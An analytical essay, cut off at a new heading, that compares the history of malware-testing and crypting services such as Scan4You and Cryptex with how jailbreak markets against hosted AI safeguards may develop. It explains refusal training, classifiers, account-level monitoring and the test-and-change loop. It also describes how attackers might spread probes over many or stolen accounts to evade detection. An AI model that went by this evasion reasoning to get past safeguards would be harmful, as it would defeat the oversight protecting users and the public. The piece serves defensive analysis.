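# What the history of antivirus evasion markets predicts for attacks on AI guardrails

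## How malware detection and AI safeguards work

Malware is software written to damage a computer, steal from it or take control of it. Antivirus software examines the files and programs on a computer and blocks the ones it classes as malware. From about 2008, malware writers could pay to test their software against many antivirus products before releasing it, and pay again to have it disguised once a product caught it. Companies that sell access to AI models now have their own defences, called safeguards or guardrails, which are meant to stop people from using the models for harm. Criminals want to get past these too, and some buy help. The market for evading antivirus software has a long public record, while the market for evading AI safeguards has a short one. How well the first predicts the second depends on how each kind of defence reaches its decisions and on who is watching while an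 attacker tests it.

### How antivirus software reaches a verdict

The oldest detection method is the signature, a pattern of bytes or some other fixed trait that an antivirus company takes from malware it has already analysed. The antivirus product checks each file against its list of signatures and blocks any that match. An attacker can avoid a match by sending every victim a different file. The 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes antivirus software as highly effective against known malware and much less effective against customised files. By then, toolkits such as Zeus and SpyEye let buyers with little skill produce their own variants.

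Heuristics loosen the match. A heuristic rule describes features that malware tends to share, so it can catch a file that no analyst has seen. One such feature is a packer, a program that compresses or scrambles another program so that its contents are unreadable until it runs. Some products flag a file merely because it is packed, others only when the packer is one that criminals favour. Harley and Canto (2011), in *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning*, point out the cost: legitimate software sometimes turns up in the same wrappers, and a rule that blocks the wrapper blocks the software with it. (Harley worked with the antivirus maker ESET, where, they report, there was a standing joke about a rival product whose main heuristic was that anything executable is suspicious.)

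Antivirus products can also check what a program does. Microsoft's documentation for its product, Defender, describes two ways of doing this. An emulation engine unpacks a file in a simulated computer and examines how it would behave. A behaviour monitor follows real processes after they start and blocks certain sequences of actions. Behaviour is harder to disguise than a pattern of bytes because, for example, repackaged ransomware still has to encrypt the victim's files.

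A reputation check is a query to the security company's servers about whether a file, address or domain is known to be bad. According to Microsoft, Defender sends its servers a small description of any file it cannot classify on its own, including fingerprints computed from the contents, who signed it, where it came from and what it has done so far. The servers often answer within milliseconds. If the description is not enough, they can request the file itself, run it in an isolated machine and apply heavier machine-learning models. By default, Defender holds a suspicious file for 10 seconds while it waits. A customer who turns the cloud service off keeps only the local detection methods.

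Those models return a probability, and somebody has to choose the cut-off for blocking a file. On 24 October 2017, a Windows user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like a Flash update but was Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware. Defender marked the file as suspicious and queried the cloud, where several models also rated it suspicious, but not with a high enough probability to block it (Microsoft, 2017). A disguise therefore only has to keep a file's score below the cut-off. The same disguise may fail against later victims, though, because Microsoft trains the models that inspect files before they run using attacks that were only stopped later, by behaviour monitoring.

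### VirusTotal and the demand for a private scanner

A multi-engine scanner checks one file with many antivirus products at once, so a malware writer can find out which products will catch a file without buying and trying each one. The best-known legitimate scanner of this kind is VirusTotal, which the Spanish company Hispasec launched in June 2004 with 11 engines and Google bought in 2012. Harley and Canto report that it handled about 5,000 files in its first month and well over 3 million in October 2009. It now uses more than 70 scanners and blocklists, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. Anyone can upload a file for free and see which products flag it.

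VirusTotal shares the results with the uploader and with the companies whose engines took part, which use them to improve their products. It also gives antivirus partners and premium customers access to the files. In 2011 it was sending the antivirus industry tens of thousands of possibly infected files a day. This sharing benefits honest users, but it means that a malware writer who tests a file there also gives a copy to the antivirus companies it has to evade.

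Detection can rise fast once a file is in circulation. *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (Abrams, 2017) describes a file that 3 of 39 products flagged on a different multi-engine scanner on 5 June 2017. On 9 June, 34 of 61 products flagged it on VirusTotal. The two scanners used different sets of engines, and the case does not prove that sample sharing caused the rise, but the four-day gap gives some idea of how quickly a new file can lose its value.

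On the last day of 2009, the journalist Brian Krebs described two businesses that sold confidential malware scans (Krebs on Security, 2009). One, av-check.com, charged $1 a file or $40 a month to scan with 22 antivirus products, and promised to delete each upload immediately and share it with nobody. The other, virtest.com, made a similar promise and said it had disabled every feature through which the products might report to their makers. It also tested exploit packs, the kits that criminals plant on websites to infect visitors' browsers, so its customers were almost certainly criminals. Both sites accepted only virtual currencies. VirusTotal scanned files for free, so customers of these sites were paying for confidentiality. Such sites are called counter-antivirus services, and the one with the fullest public record is Scan4You, which ran from 2009 to 2017.

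Sellers call malware "fully undetectable", or FUD, when no tested product flags it, but that result holds only for those products at the time of the test. Multi-engine scanners typically run stripped-down, command-line versions of the engines. Harley and Canto note that many of these engines emulate a file briefly, but the scanner never actually runs it, so the test leaves out behaviour monitoring. It also leaves out checks on the email or website that delivered the file. Abrams says that antivirus makers sometimes hide a detection from public scanners' results because malware authors are looking. A private service avoids this problem, but if it cuts its products off from their makers to keep the customer's file secret, it also loses their reputation checks. Its test then becomes less realistic as more of the decision moves to the makers' servers.

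### The layers around a hosted AI model

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers but never have a copy of the model, so the developer can place safeguards at several points between the request and the answer.

One safeguard is trained into the model itself. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes safety examples as pairing requests that break the rules with the response the model should give. This is called refusal training. The tendency it produces carries over to many requests that were not among the examples but fails on some others, and the examples can never cover every possible input. The paper compares refusal training to securing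 the internet's routing system, which engineers have had to do long after designing it.

Classifiers are separate models that read the request or the answer and block what they score as harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a rival model on Claude's output. When a classifier blocks something, an older, weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. That happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. These classifiers have the same cut-off problem as Defender, and Anthropic deals with it by deliberately blocking a band of requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. AI companies can be stricter than antivirus makers because a customer whose request is wrongly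 blocked still gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, while one whose payroll program is wrongly blocked loses a working day.

Account enforcement means looking across a customer's activity for misuse that no single request reveals, then limiting, banning or identifying that customer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from separate conversations. Under OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), users flagged as potentially high risk can be given a more cautious version of the same model. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI also said it would limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to selected testers at first. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this rule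 overrides contracts under which business customers had arranged for Anthropic to retain nothing.

Several layers protect better than one only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) raises the concern that a monitor may add little to the model's own refusals.

A jailbreak is an input, however worded, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July 2026 is also based on results. It runs from 0 to 4 and scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could get it. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools scores 0. Anthropic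 illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one that does so today scores 0 because every scanner finds Log4Shell.

Antivirus evasion has no equivalent of that first score. Somebody who evades antivirus already has the malware and wants it to run, whereas somebody who jailbreaks a model wants work from it that they cannot get elsewhere, or cannot get as cheaply. If that is right, the price of a jailbreak should fall whenever an unguarded model becomes as capable as the guarded one, even if the jailbreak still works.

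### The test-and-change loop

Attackers in both fields work the same way. They write a malicious program or prompt, test it against the defence, and use the results to revise it until it passes. They then release it, and replace it when a defender catches it.

Harley and Canto observed the last step in TDSS, a malware family whose operators paid affiliates for each computer they infected. An affiliate could download the current installer and statistics on how many antivirus products detected it. Once most products detected it, the affiliate received a newly repacked copy. The operators' instructions to affiliates involved a private scanner, which Harley and Canto describe as something like VirusTotal for criminals.

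An attacker can test a hosted model by sending a request and reading the reply. OpenAI's own testing uses automated attackers that do this over several turns, adjusting to the model's answers. It then reports a worst case, in which the model passes only if none of *n* attempts yields harmful help. Suppose each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*. The model would then withstand all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for a *p* of 1% is about 37% after a hundred attempts and under 1% after five hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because repeating a failed idea is less likely to work than the formula assumes, and applying a lesson from the last refusal is more likely to. Still, the formula shows why attackers value cheap, unlimited testing, and why a defence that cuts *n*, by closing accounts or slowing each attempt, can help as much as one that lowers *p*.

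Williams-King and colleagues call jailbreaking an arms race and expect attackers to keep winning as long as a new attack takes far fewer resources than a new defence. That was a fair description of fine-tuning alone, but it fits less well when classifiers are placed in front of the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), published the following month, reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak but refused too many harmless requests.

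### Three questions for the comparison

Antivirus makers supply their detectors to anyone who buys a licence. A criminal can install one, disconnect it from the internet and test malware against it as often as they like. The scanning service av-check.com needed little more than 22 such licences and a server. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do this with those companies' hosted models and classifiers. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run them and decide which safeguards to leave on. The contrast between antivirus software and hosted models was sharper in 2009 than it is now, because antivirus makers have since moved much of the decision about whether a file is malicious onto their own servers.

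Only the customer and the operator see a test run in a private scanner. Every test of a hosted model reaches the developer's servers under some account, and on Anthropic's most capable models it stays on file for a month. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. That plan works only if the company can recognise that a series of tests came from one person. An attacker who spreads the tests over many accounts, or over stolen ones, regains some of the privacy that virtest.com used to sell.

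A repacked malware file has to evade detection only until it has installed itself, and its maker can repack it again the next week. Some jailbreaks also need to work only briefly, for instance to produce a single fraudulent letter, but others must work for much longer. In its May 2025 report on safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic assumes that a would-be weapon maker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so the jailbreak would have to keep working throughout that time.

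Developers have varied widely in how quickly they close the gap. Williams-King and colleagues cite one simple phrase that overrode developers' instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. In 2026, after Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it (Anthropic, 2026). The model was offline at the time because of US export controls, which the government lifted after 19 days, and it returned with the added limits on 1 July (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). A classifier on the developer's servers protects every user as soon as it goes live, whereas a new antivirus signature protects only the computers that have downloaded it. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing against its new models, which makes old ones a poor choice to stockpile.

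## Scan4You, a paid service for testing malware, 2009–2017

### Scanners before Scan4You

Malware authors were checking their files against many antivirus products at once before Scan4You opened. In *Quality Assurance in Malware Attacks*, the security researcher Dancho Danchev (2008) described programs that did this offline, using pirated copies of the products on the malware author's own computer. One program, which Danchev had listed that April, bundled 19 products, including Kaspersky, McAfee, Norton and Trend Micro. It sent nothing to the antivirus companies, and its users paid no licence fees. But they presumably had to keep 19 sets of signatures up to date, which is difficult with pirated copies.

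Some malware authors had used VirusTotal. Shark, a popular malware kit, could automatically submit each new file it built there to confirm that few antivirus products detected it. Low detection rates also helped sell crypting services, which repackage malware so that antivirus products no longer recognise it. Until the beginning of 2008, VirusTotal let uploaders choose not to have their samples distributed.

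Danchev thought the offline scanners were a fad, because criminals had spent the previous two years building paid web services that did more. These services scanned a file on a schedule and sent the customer the results over the chat systems ICQ or Jabber. A customer could also submit the web address where the malware was hosted, and the service would fetch and scan the copy that victims were getting. One service planned to add results from behaviour-based detection.

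Krebs on Security reported on two such services at the end of 2009. One, av-check.com, ran every antivirus product at its highest heuristic setting. It was also preparing a test of whether malware would work inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers use to study samples. Much malware shuts itself down when it detects a virtual machine, so the test would check the customer's malware as well as the antivirus products.

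Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* suggests that some of these services began as internal tools of criminal groups such as Rove Digital, which later opened them to business associates and then to anyone who would pay. This seems plausible because a group that has already built a scanner for its own malware can sell access at little extra cost.

### What customers paid for

Ruslans Bondars, a software developer in Riga, and his childhood friend Jurijs Martisevs ran Scan4You. It opened on 1 October 2009 with 16 antivirus engines, according to news updates that the security company NetWitness (2010) copied from scan4u.biz, one of the service's addresses. By the following April it had 30. *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service* (Paganini, 2018) reports that it had as many as 40.

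Like av-check.com and virtest.com, Scan4You offered its customers confidentiality. Krebs (2010) quotes the site's assurance that it had disabled the reporting features in its antivirus engines, including Microsoft's SpyNet and ESET's ThreatSense.Net.

A single check on Scan4You cost 15 cents, less than a sixth of what av-check.com charged. A monthly plan cost $25 in May 2010 and later $30, which bought 100,000 scans. A customer who used the whole allowance paid $0.0003 a scan ($30 ÷ 100,000), 1/500 of the single-check price. The $30 plan was cheaper than single checks for anyone who needed more than 200 scans a month ($30 ÷ $0.15). An attacker on the plan could keep revising and retesting a file until it passed, at almost no extra cost per attempt.

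Few people would make 100,000 checks by hand, so much of the demand probably came from automation. One automated option let customers have a file rescanned every one to 24 hours and receive an alert, by email or chat, when another product began to detect it. If each rescan counted as a scan, checking one file hourly for 30 days would take 720 scans and cost $108 at the single-scan price. The alerts automated the last step of the test-and-change loop, finding out when a file needed to be replaced.

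Scan4You also had an application programming interface (API), through which other software could submit files and collect results. The developer of Citadel, a toolkit that criminals used to take money from victims' bank accounts, built the API into Citadel so that its users could scan their malware without visiting Scan4You's website. An update in March 2010 let API users exclude particular antivirus products from scans, which would be useful to someone who knew which products the intended victims had installed.

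On 19 October 2009, within three weeks of opening, Scan4You expanded beyond files and began checking whether a domain or internet address appeared on lists of known bad ones, such as Google Safe Browsing and Spamhaus. In March 2010 it added tests for exploit packs. Scan4You visited the customer's pack from a single address of its own, and the operators reminded customers to reset their visitor statistics before the test or stop the pack from blocking repeat visits.

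Resellers offered Scan4You's scans under their own names. Martisevs handled advertising, technical support and franchising, as The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S.* describes. Entrepreneurs outside Russia could pay to open a local scanning site that ran on Scan4You's equipment. Indetectables served Spanish speakers and RazorScanner served Germans, while the British site reFUD.me used the API. The resellers brought in customers who might never have found a Russian-language service.

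Much of the work was routine upkeep. In their updates, the operators recorded new engine versions and hardware upgrades, apologised for disruption from a denial-of-service attack, and warned in May 2010 that support would be online less often for ten days. By the end of that month, the scan4u.biz address no longer appeared in the domain registry, but the site was still reachable, so suspending a domain name was evidently not enough to close the business. The operators were hosting or relaying the site through Gumblar, a criminal network that NetWitness traced to at least 376 domains and 43 internet addresses.

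### Small revenue, large losses

Trend Micro estimated from Scan4You's scans and prices that the service could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, equivalent to 500 customers on the $30 plan or 100,000 single scans. It added that revenue may eventually have doubled or tripled, which would still be far less than criminals could make from click fraud or from stealing through online banking. That growth seems at odds with Trend Micro's own finding that use of the service fell from the autumn of 2013 until about April 2016. Bondars received half the proceeds.

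Any estimate of Scan4You's revenue based on its number of checks depends heavily on how customers paid. The service announced its 500,000th check on 23 February 2010, after less than five months, or roughly 3,400 checks a day. If customers had paid for each check individually, the revenue would have been $75,000. If they had all paid the later subscription rate and used their full allowances, it would have been $150. The true figure was somewhere in between.

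Prosecutors connected far larger losses to customers. One customer tested malware that then stole about 40 million payment card numbers and about 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details from shops across the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*. One retailer spent about $292 million as a result. The department did not name it, but the date and description match the November 2013 breach of Target. Citadel, the toolkit with Scan4You built in, infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses.

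The Daily Beast, citing Martisevs's plea documents, reports that the thieves in the retail case submitted variations of their card-stealing program four times over two weeks. They released it on the weekend after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest of the year for American shops. At the price for a single check, four checks cost 60 cents.

At Bondars's sentencing in September 2018, the court found a loss of $20.5 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* does not break that figure down. The retailer's costs and the Citadel losses together come to about $792 million, less than 4% of the total. When the jury convicted Bondars four months earlier, a senior department official had spoken of hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. The court's figure presumably includes losses from other malware that customers tested,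 but without a breakdown it is hard to use as evidence of anything except how seriously the court took the offence.

Even the smaller sums measure the damage the malware did, and testing was only one step in making it work. The Target thieves submitted several versions, which suggests they were revising between tests but does not show that the first version would have failed. Isolating Scan4You's share of the damage would require knowing how much the same malware would have done without testing.

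Still, the gap between the two sets of figures is so wide that it would remain even if most of these doubts were justified. If testing contributed even 1% of the $792 million, that would be nearly $8 million, while Scan4You's total revenue would have been about $1.4 million if it had earned $15,000 every month it was open. A service can be cheap because it costs little to provide, even when it is worth much more to its users. Judging the threat from a market in AI jailbreaks by adding up what the sellers earn could therefore lead to a large underestimate.

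### How the tests leaked

Scan4You only partly kept its promise of confidentiality. It stopped its Trend Micro software from reporting on the files it scanned. But it also checked domains, web addresses and IP addresses against Trend Micro's reputation system, and Trend Micro could see those queries.

File scans worked without a connection to the antivirus maker, but Trend Micro's reputation system ran on the company's servers. To check whether the system had marked a domain as malicious, Scan4You had to send Trend Micro the domain name.

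Trend Micro noticed Scan4You in 2012 while studying a private exploit kit called g01pack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Court Convicts Scan4You Mastermind*, IP addresses in Latvia were looking up the web addresses that hosted the kit's exploits minutes before criminals used them. The same IP addresses were also looking up many web addresses unrelated to g01pack, because the scanner served many attackers.

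From then on, Trend Micro could watch Scan4You's customers prepare their attacks. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* explains that just before a new campaign, a malware author would usually check the pages that victims would land on and the command-and-control servers, from which the attacker directs infected computers. Trend Micro reports that in many cases it could block the new domains before the author used them, so testing the domains made them less useful to the customer.

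Trend Micro doesn't give a number for "many cases", and it has an interest in presenting the episode as a success. The benefit was also limited, because blocking a domain protects only people whose software uses that blocklist, and the attacker can register another domain and keep the malware. A company in this position also has a reason not to block every domain it sees. If every domain that Scan4You checked appeared on Trend Micro's blocklist the next day, customers would soon notice, helped by the scheduled checks they had paid for.

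Two other large services, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, made the same mistake as Scan4You by turning off reports about files but still sending reputation checks. Three separate operators left this gap, which suggests that it was difficult to avoid without giving up part of the product. Customers about to start a campaign want to know whether their domains are already on a blocklist, and a service can't find that out from local software alone.

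Trend Micro could see the queries, but it also had to recognise that they came from a testing service. Scan4You made this easy by sending large numbers of them from a few Latvian addresses, shortly before attacks that Trend Micro could observe. The developer of a hosted AI model also sees every test, but cannot count on attackers to make their tests so easy to recognise.

### The prosecution

Trend Micro gave its findings to the FBI in the spring of 2014. The operators already had some warning. In the ruling on Bondars's appeal, *United States of America v. Ruslans Bondars*, Judge Diaz (2020) describes 2013 messages in which Martisevs told Bondars that US authorities were investigating Scan4You, and Bondars replied that they needed to be discreet. Martisevs later sent Bondars news of a partner's arrest in Britain and an article that called Scan4You perhaps the best-known counter-antivirus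 service. They discussed scaling back but carried on as before.

Bondars and Martisevs had not hidden their identities very well. Bondars had registered control servers for banking malware with a Gmail account that carried his real name and a photograph he also used on Facebook. The phone number on Scan4You's account with WebMoney, an online payment system, matched one in the registration records of Martisevs's domains. Both men had worked in online crime since at least 2006. They had been involved with Eva Pharmacy, a spam operation that sold prescription drugs illegally, and had used Scan4You to develop their own malware.

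Martisevs lived in Moscow, out of reach of American prosecutors, until officers took him off a train at the Latvian border in April 2017. Bondars was already in Latvia, and the FBI had both men extradited. Scan4You went offline that May. The Russian government called Martisevs's arrest a kidnapping. At the trial a co-conspirator testified that the pair had worked with Russian law enforcement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (2018).

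Martisevs pleaded guilty in March 2018 to conspiracy and to aiding and abetting computer intrusion. Bondars went to trial two months later. After five days, the jury found him guilty of conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and aiding and abetting intrusions. It acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud.

Bondars's defence was that Scan4You was a legitimate tool and that he was not responsible for what strangers did with it. The legality of such sites had been an open question in 2010, when a reader of Krebs's post on Scan4You wondered whether they broke any law or only the licence terms of the antivirus products. Under US law, a person aids and abets a crime by taking an active step to further it, intending to make it easier to commit. Building and selling the scanner was plainly an active step, so the dispute was about intention. Bondars said he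 had never communicated with customers and knew nothing of their plans.

Diaz compared the case with an earlier one about a man who sold blank plastic cards to middlemen, who turned them into counterfeit credit cards. The court held that a seller who knew this and kept supplying them must have intended the counterfeiting. Scan4You's operators advertised on hacking forums, advertised other people's malware on their own site, used aliases, discussed the risk of arrest, and tested their own malware with the service. A jury could infer from this that they meant to help criminals.

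That reasoning does not make it a crime to scan files with the reporting turned off. The prosecution depended on the operators' messages, advertisements and conduct, and on one partner's testimony against the other. An operator who sold the same scans to "security testers" and never put anything incriminating in writing would have been harder to convict. The opinion is also unpublished, so it does not bind other courts in the same circuit.

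One argument at the trial concerned the leak. An FBI agent had testified that court orders and the contents of email accounts led to Bondars. The defence maintained that the information really came from Trend Micro, which it accused of improperly entering Scan4You's administrative page. The agent conceded that the FBI "may have" relied on the company. The appeal court did not decide whether Trend Micro had entered the page, because the only question before it was whether the trial judge had allowed enough cross-examination. Trend Micro attributes what it knew to the reputation checks. (The defence had a further use for the accusation, as an illustration of why an honest person might want an anonymous scanner.)

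Bondars received 168 months (14 years) in prison and three years of supervised release. The appeal court upheld the convictions in January 2020. Martisevs received 78 months in April 2019, although the plea agreement had been expected to limit the sentence to about 30 months. The sentence included $8.8 million in restitution, according to Martisevs's lawyer in TASS's *US court sentences Russian to 6.5 years in jail on cybercrime charges* (2019). Even if Scan4You had earned three times Trend Micro's 2013 estimate every month it existed, its total revenue would have been less than half the restitution.

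### Where the customers went

Scan4You was the largest service of its kind that Trend Micro knew of. When it closed, the company expected many of its customers to move to VirusCheckMate, which it describes as the only other major service still online. But in the reputation checks that had exposed Scan4You, Trend Micro found no significant growth in those coming from VirusCheckMate after May 2017. It concluded that most of Scan4You's users seemed to have stopped using a public counter-antivirus service. In its shorter summary, Trend Micro omitted the word "public" and so made the considerably larger claim that most had apparently stopped using such a service altogether.

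There is fairly good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that the people who checked domains at Scan4You did not move to VirusCheckMate in large numbers. Trend Micro had watched both services through the same channel for years, so it should have seen domain checks at VirusCheckMate rise if they had, but it saw no rise.

It is difficult to conclude more than that. Trend Micro could see checks of domains and addresses but not file scans, which both services had stopped reporting. A customer who moved to VirusCheckMate only to scan files would not have appeared in the data. The data were also only a sample, so Trend Micro left the vertical scale off its chart of the three services' web checks for 2015. The total could also have stayed flat if VirusCheckMate gained some of Scan4You's customers while losing some of its own, who had just seen what could happen to a similar service.

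Use of Scan4You had also changed a good deal before it was shut down. Web checks fell for about two and a half years from the autumn of 2013, then picked up again and continued until the operators' arrests. The decline began in the year when Martisevs heard of the American investigation, but nothing shows that customers knew of it. The arrests of resellers don't fit the pattern neatly either, since police arrested reFUD.me's owner in 2015, during the decline, and RazorScanner's in April 2016, just as business was recovering. Because these swings were large and have no settled explanation, it is hard to say how much traffic VirusCheckMate should have gained in an ordinary year, let alone after a shock.

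Scan4You's customers had other services they could use. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus*, a general explainer, names a free service called NoDistribute alongside Scan4You and RazorScanner. According to The Hacker News (2018), prosecutors said that Scan4You had inspired many copycats and that such services had become readily available online. Prosecutors have reason to stress a defendant's influence, but if they were right, customers could have spread out among small sites without a noticeable increase in use at any of them.

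Private testing is the largest gap, because someone who scans files on a disconnected computer sends Trend Micro nothing, and an occasional domain look-up from an ordinary address would not stand out from those of honest users. The offline scanners of 2008 needed no service, and in October 2009 Scan4You released a utility that helped customers check files on their own systems. One reader commented on Krebs's 2010 post that anyone able to write malware could probably automate the scanning with a few virtual machines, and would be safer doing so than trusting a third party. Another wondered whether the police might be running such a site or might take one over, a worry that must have seemed more serious after the arrests.

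Trend Micro argues that closing these services mainly hurts beginners, who find it easier to start a criminal career when they can rent the tools, and raises costs for experienced groups. That fits the flat numbers at VirusCheckMate reasonably well, since beginners may have given up while groups with more skill or money tested in private. That would be a gain, but a smaller one than if most of Scan4You's customers had stopped testing. Public testing also continued after Scan4You closed. In 2025 the authorities seized AVCheck, which ITPro's *AVCheck cyber crime service snared in police takedown* describes as one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world.

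## Crypting services, from Cryptex to the AVCheck seizures of 2025

A malware author can scan a file to learn which antivirus products detect it, then use a crypting service to hide it from them. Some businesses have sold both services, which makes commercial sense because customers who have just seen a bad scan result are the most likely to buy crypting.

### What a crypting service sells

Crypters generally encrypt malware and place it inside another program, called a stub, which decrypts it when the file runs. If an antivirus company learns to recognise a stub, every crypter customer using it needs a new one.

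Sellers charge for protection against this. Recorded Future's *Malware Crypting Services and the Threat Actors Who Sell Them*, a survey of 24 sellers that runs to May 2026, describes one who charges $2,500 a month for a stub shared among up to five customers, or $6,000 for a private stub. The price also determines the "cleaning time", which Recorded Future takes to mean how soon the seller will repackage a file after a customer reports a detection. This takes 24 to 48 hours for a shared stub, 24 hours for a private one, and almost no time for customers who buy the $20,000 package.

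If each of the five pays the full price, a shared stub earns the seller $12,500 a month, more than twice what a private one earns. The customers bear the risk, since any of them can expose the stub by using it carelessly or on too many victims. A jailbreak supplied to several customers would have the same weakness, and every use of it would also pass through the model developer's servers.

So a large part of what these customers buy is upkeep. A disguise that works today is worth much less without a promise of another one when it fails. (Sellers of AI accounts make a comparable promise when they guarantee to replace an account that stops working.)

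### How often criminals repackaged malware

Caballero, Grier and colleagues measured this upkeep in *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011) by infiltrating four pay-per-install services, which infect computers for clients. A client supplies the malware, chooses how many computers to infect and in which countries, and pays for each installation. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the countries most in demand, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular, mostly in Asia.

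These services relied on affiliates for much of the infecting. The affiliates spread a small program that downloaded the clients' malware. The researchers wrote programs that imitated these downloaders but did not run the malware they requested or report an installation. Between August 2010 and February 2011 they collected about 1.06 million files, of which 9,153 were distinct.

In August 2010, the average malware family got a new file every 11 days. Excluding kits that several criminals might have been using independently, the ten families that turned up most often got one every 6.5 days on average. Two slow families raise that average, including one that used the same file for 28 days. The median for the ten is just under three days. The fastest, a fake antivirus program called Securitysuite, got a new file about every nine hours.

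Caballero and colleagues counted any change in a file's fingerprint as repackaging, so some of these changes may have been updates to the malware itself. The intervals also don't show how long each disguise went undetected, because a criminal might replace a file on a schedule, well before any product detected it. Clients usually disguised their own malware, often with packers they had bought, while the pay-per-install services disguised the affiliates' downloaders. The services also told clients and affiliates not to test on free scanners, because those scanners shared samples with antivirus companies.

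One service, Zlob, had fully automated the work. The researchers requested its downloader 27 times in a row for the same affiliate and received 27 different working files. A signature for one exact file would have missed the other 26. But the files were all the same size and presumably had much else in common, so a signature for the wrapper might have caught them all.

The malware's behavior changed more slowly than its appearance. The researchers sorted their files by the network traffic they produced and wrote signatures for that traffic from the August collection. Those signatures matched 92% of August's downloads, 86% of September's and 77% of October's. They matched only 36% of distinct files, so the high figures are largely due to a few popular programs that the researchers downloaded repeatedly. Even so, a signature that still works after two months is much better than one that stops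 working in three days.

### Cryptex and reFUD.me

Goncalo Esteves of Colchester, England, who traded as KillaMuvz, sold crypting to people without much money. According to the National Crime Agency's *Cyber criminal made thousands of pounds with product-testing site for hackers*, a month of his Cryptex Lite cost $7.99 (about £5) and a lifetime licence for Cryptex Reborn cost $90 (about £60). He gave technical support through a dedicated Skype account and accepted Bitcoin and Amazon vouchers as well as ordinary money.

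The agency found that he had made £32,000 from more than 800 PayPal payments between 2011 and 2015, or just under £40 a payment. That average is much closer to the price of a lifetime licence than to the price of a month, so many customers seem to have chosen the longer licences. A lifetime licence is an odd way to sell a product that needs constant updating, because the customer pays once and the seller has to keep working. Esteves did improve Cryptex over the years, but he had less reason to do so for old customers than a seller who charged monthly would have had.

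His testing site, reFUD.me, resold Scan4You's scans. It was probably created in February 2015, the date Kovacs gives in *Briton Pleads Guilty to Running Malware Services*. The Register's *Essex black hat behind Cryptex and reFUD gets two years behind bars* gives the site's dates as October 2011 to November 2015, but Kovacs gives October 2011 as the month Cryptex became available. The Register seems to have applied the dates of the whole business to the website.

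The difference affects estimates of how busy the site was. By the time it closed, reFUD.me claimed to have carried out 1.2 million scans. That would be about 4,400 a day over nine months, more than Scan4You had handled in its first few months, but only about 800 a day over four years. The figure is the site's own, and Esteves had an incentive to make the site look popular.

Sources also differ on whether customers had to pay. The National Crime Agency says the scans were available for a fee, but it also quotes Esteves's advertisement on a hacking forum, which described the site as a free service. Perhaps only basic scans were free. Esteves could have afforded to give them all away, since 1.2 million scans would have cost him $360 at Scan4You's bulk rate of $30 per 100,000. Customers whose files were detected would also have had a reason to buy Cryptex.

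Police arrested Esteves in November 2015, after an investigation by the agency and Trend Micro. In March 2017 he still insisted his software was for legitimate use, but in January 2018 he pleaded guilty to two computer misuse offences and one of money laundering. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison the following month.

Esteves was convicted partly because he had discussed with customers how to use his software for criminal purposes, whereas Bondars had been able to argue that he never communicated with Scan4You's customers. The Register describes one customer of Esteves who wanted to spy on his ex-girlfriend with a remote-access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. Esteves first suggested doing something nice for her instead, then sold him the program.

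Nobody has established how much Esteves earned. Prosecutors estimated that his Bitcoin had been worth £500,000 at its height, but its value later fell 97%, to £15,700. Transfers out of his wallet are a more likely explanation for most of that fall than the price crash The Register cites, because Bitcoin had lost far less than 97% of its value by then. Investigators could not trace where the transfers went.

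### Crypt4U and the Kelihos botnet

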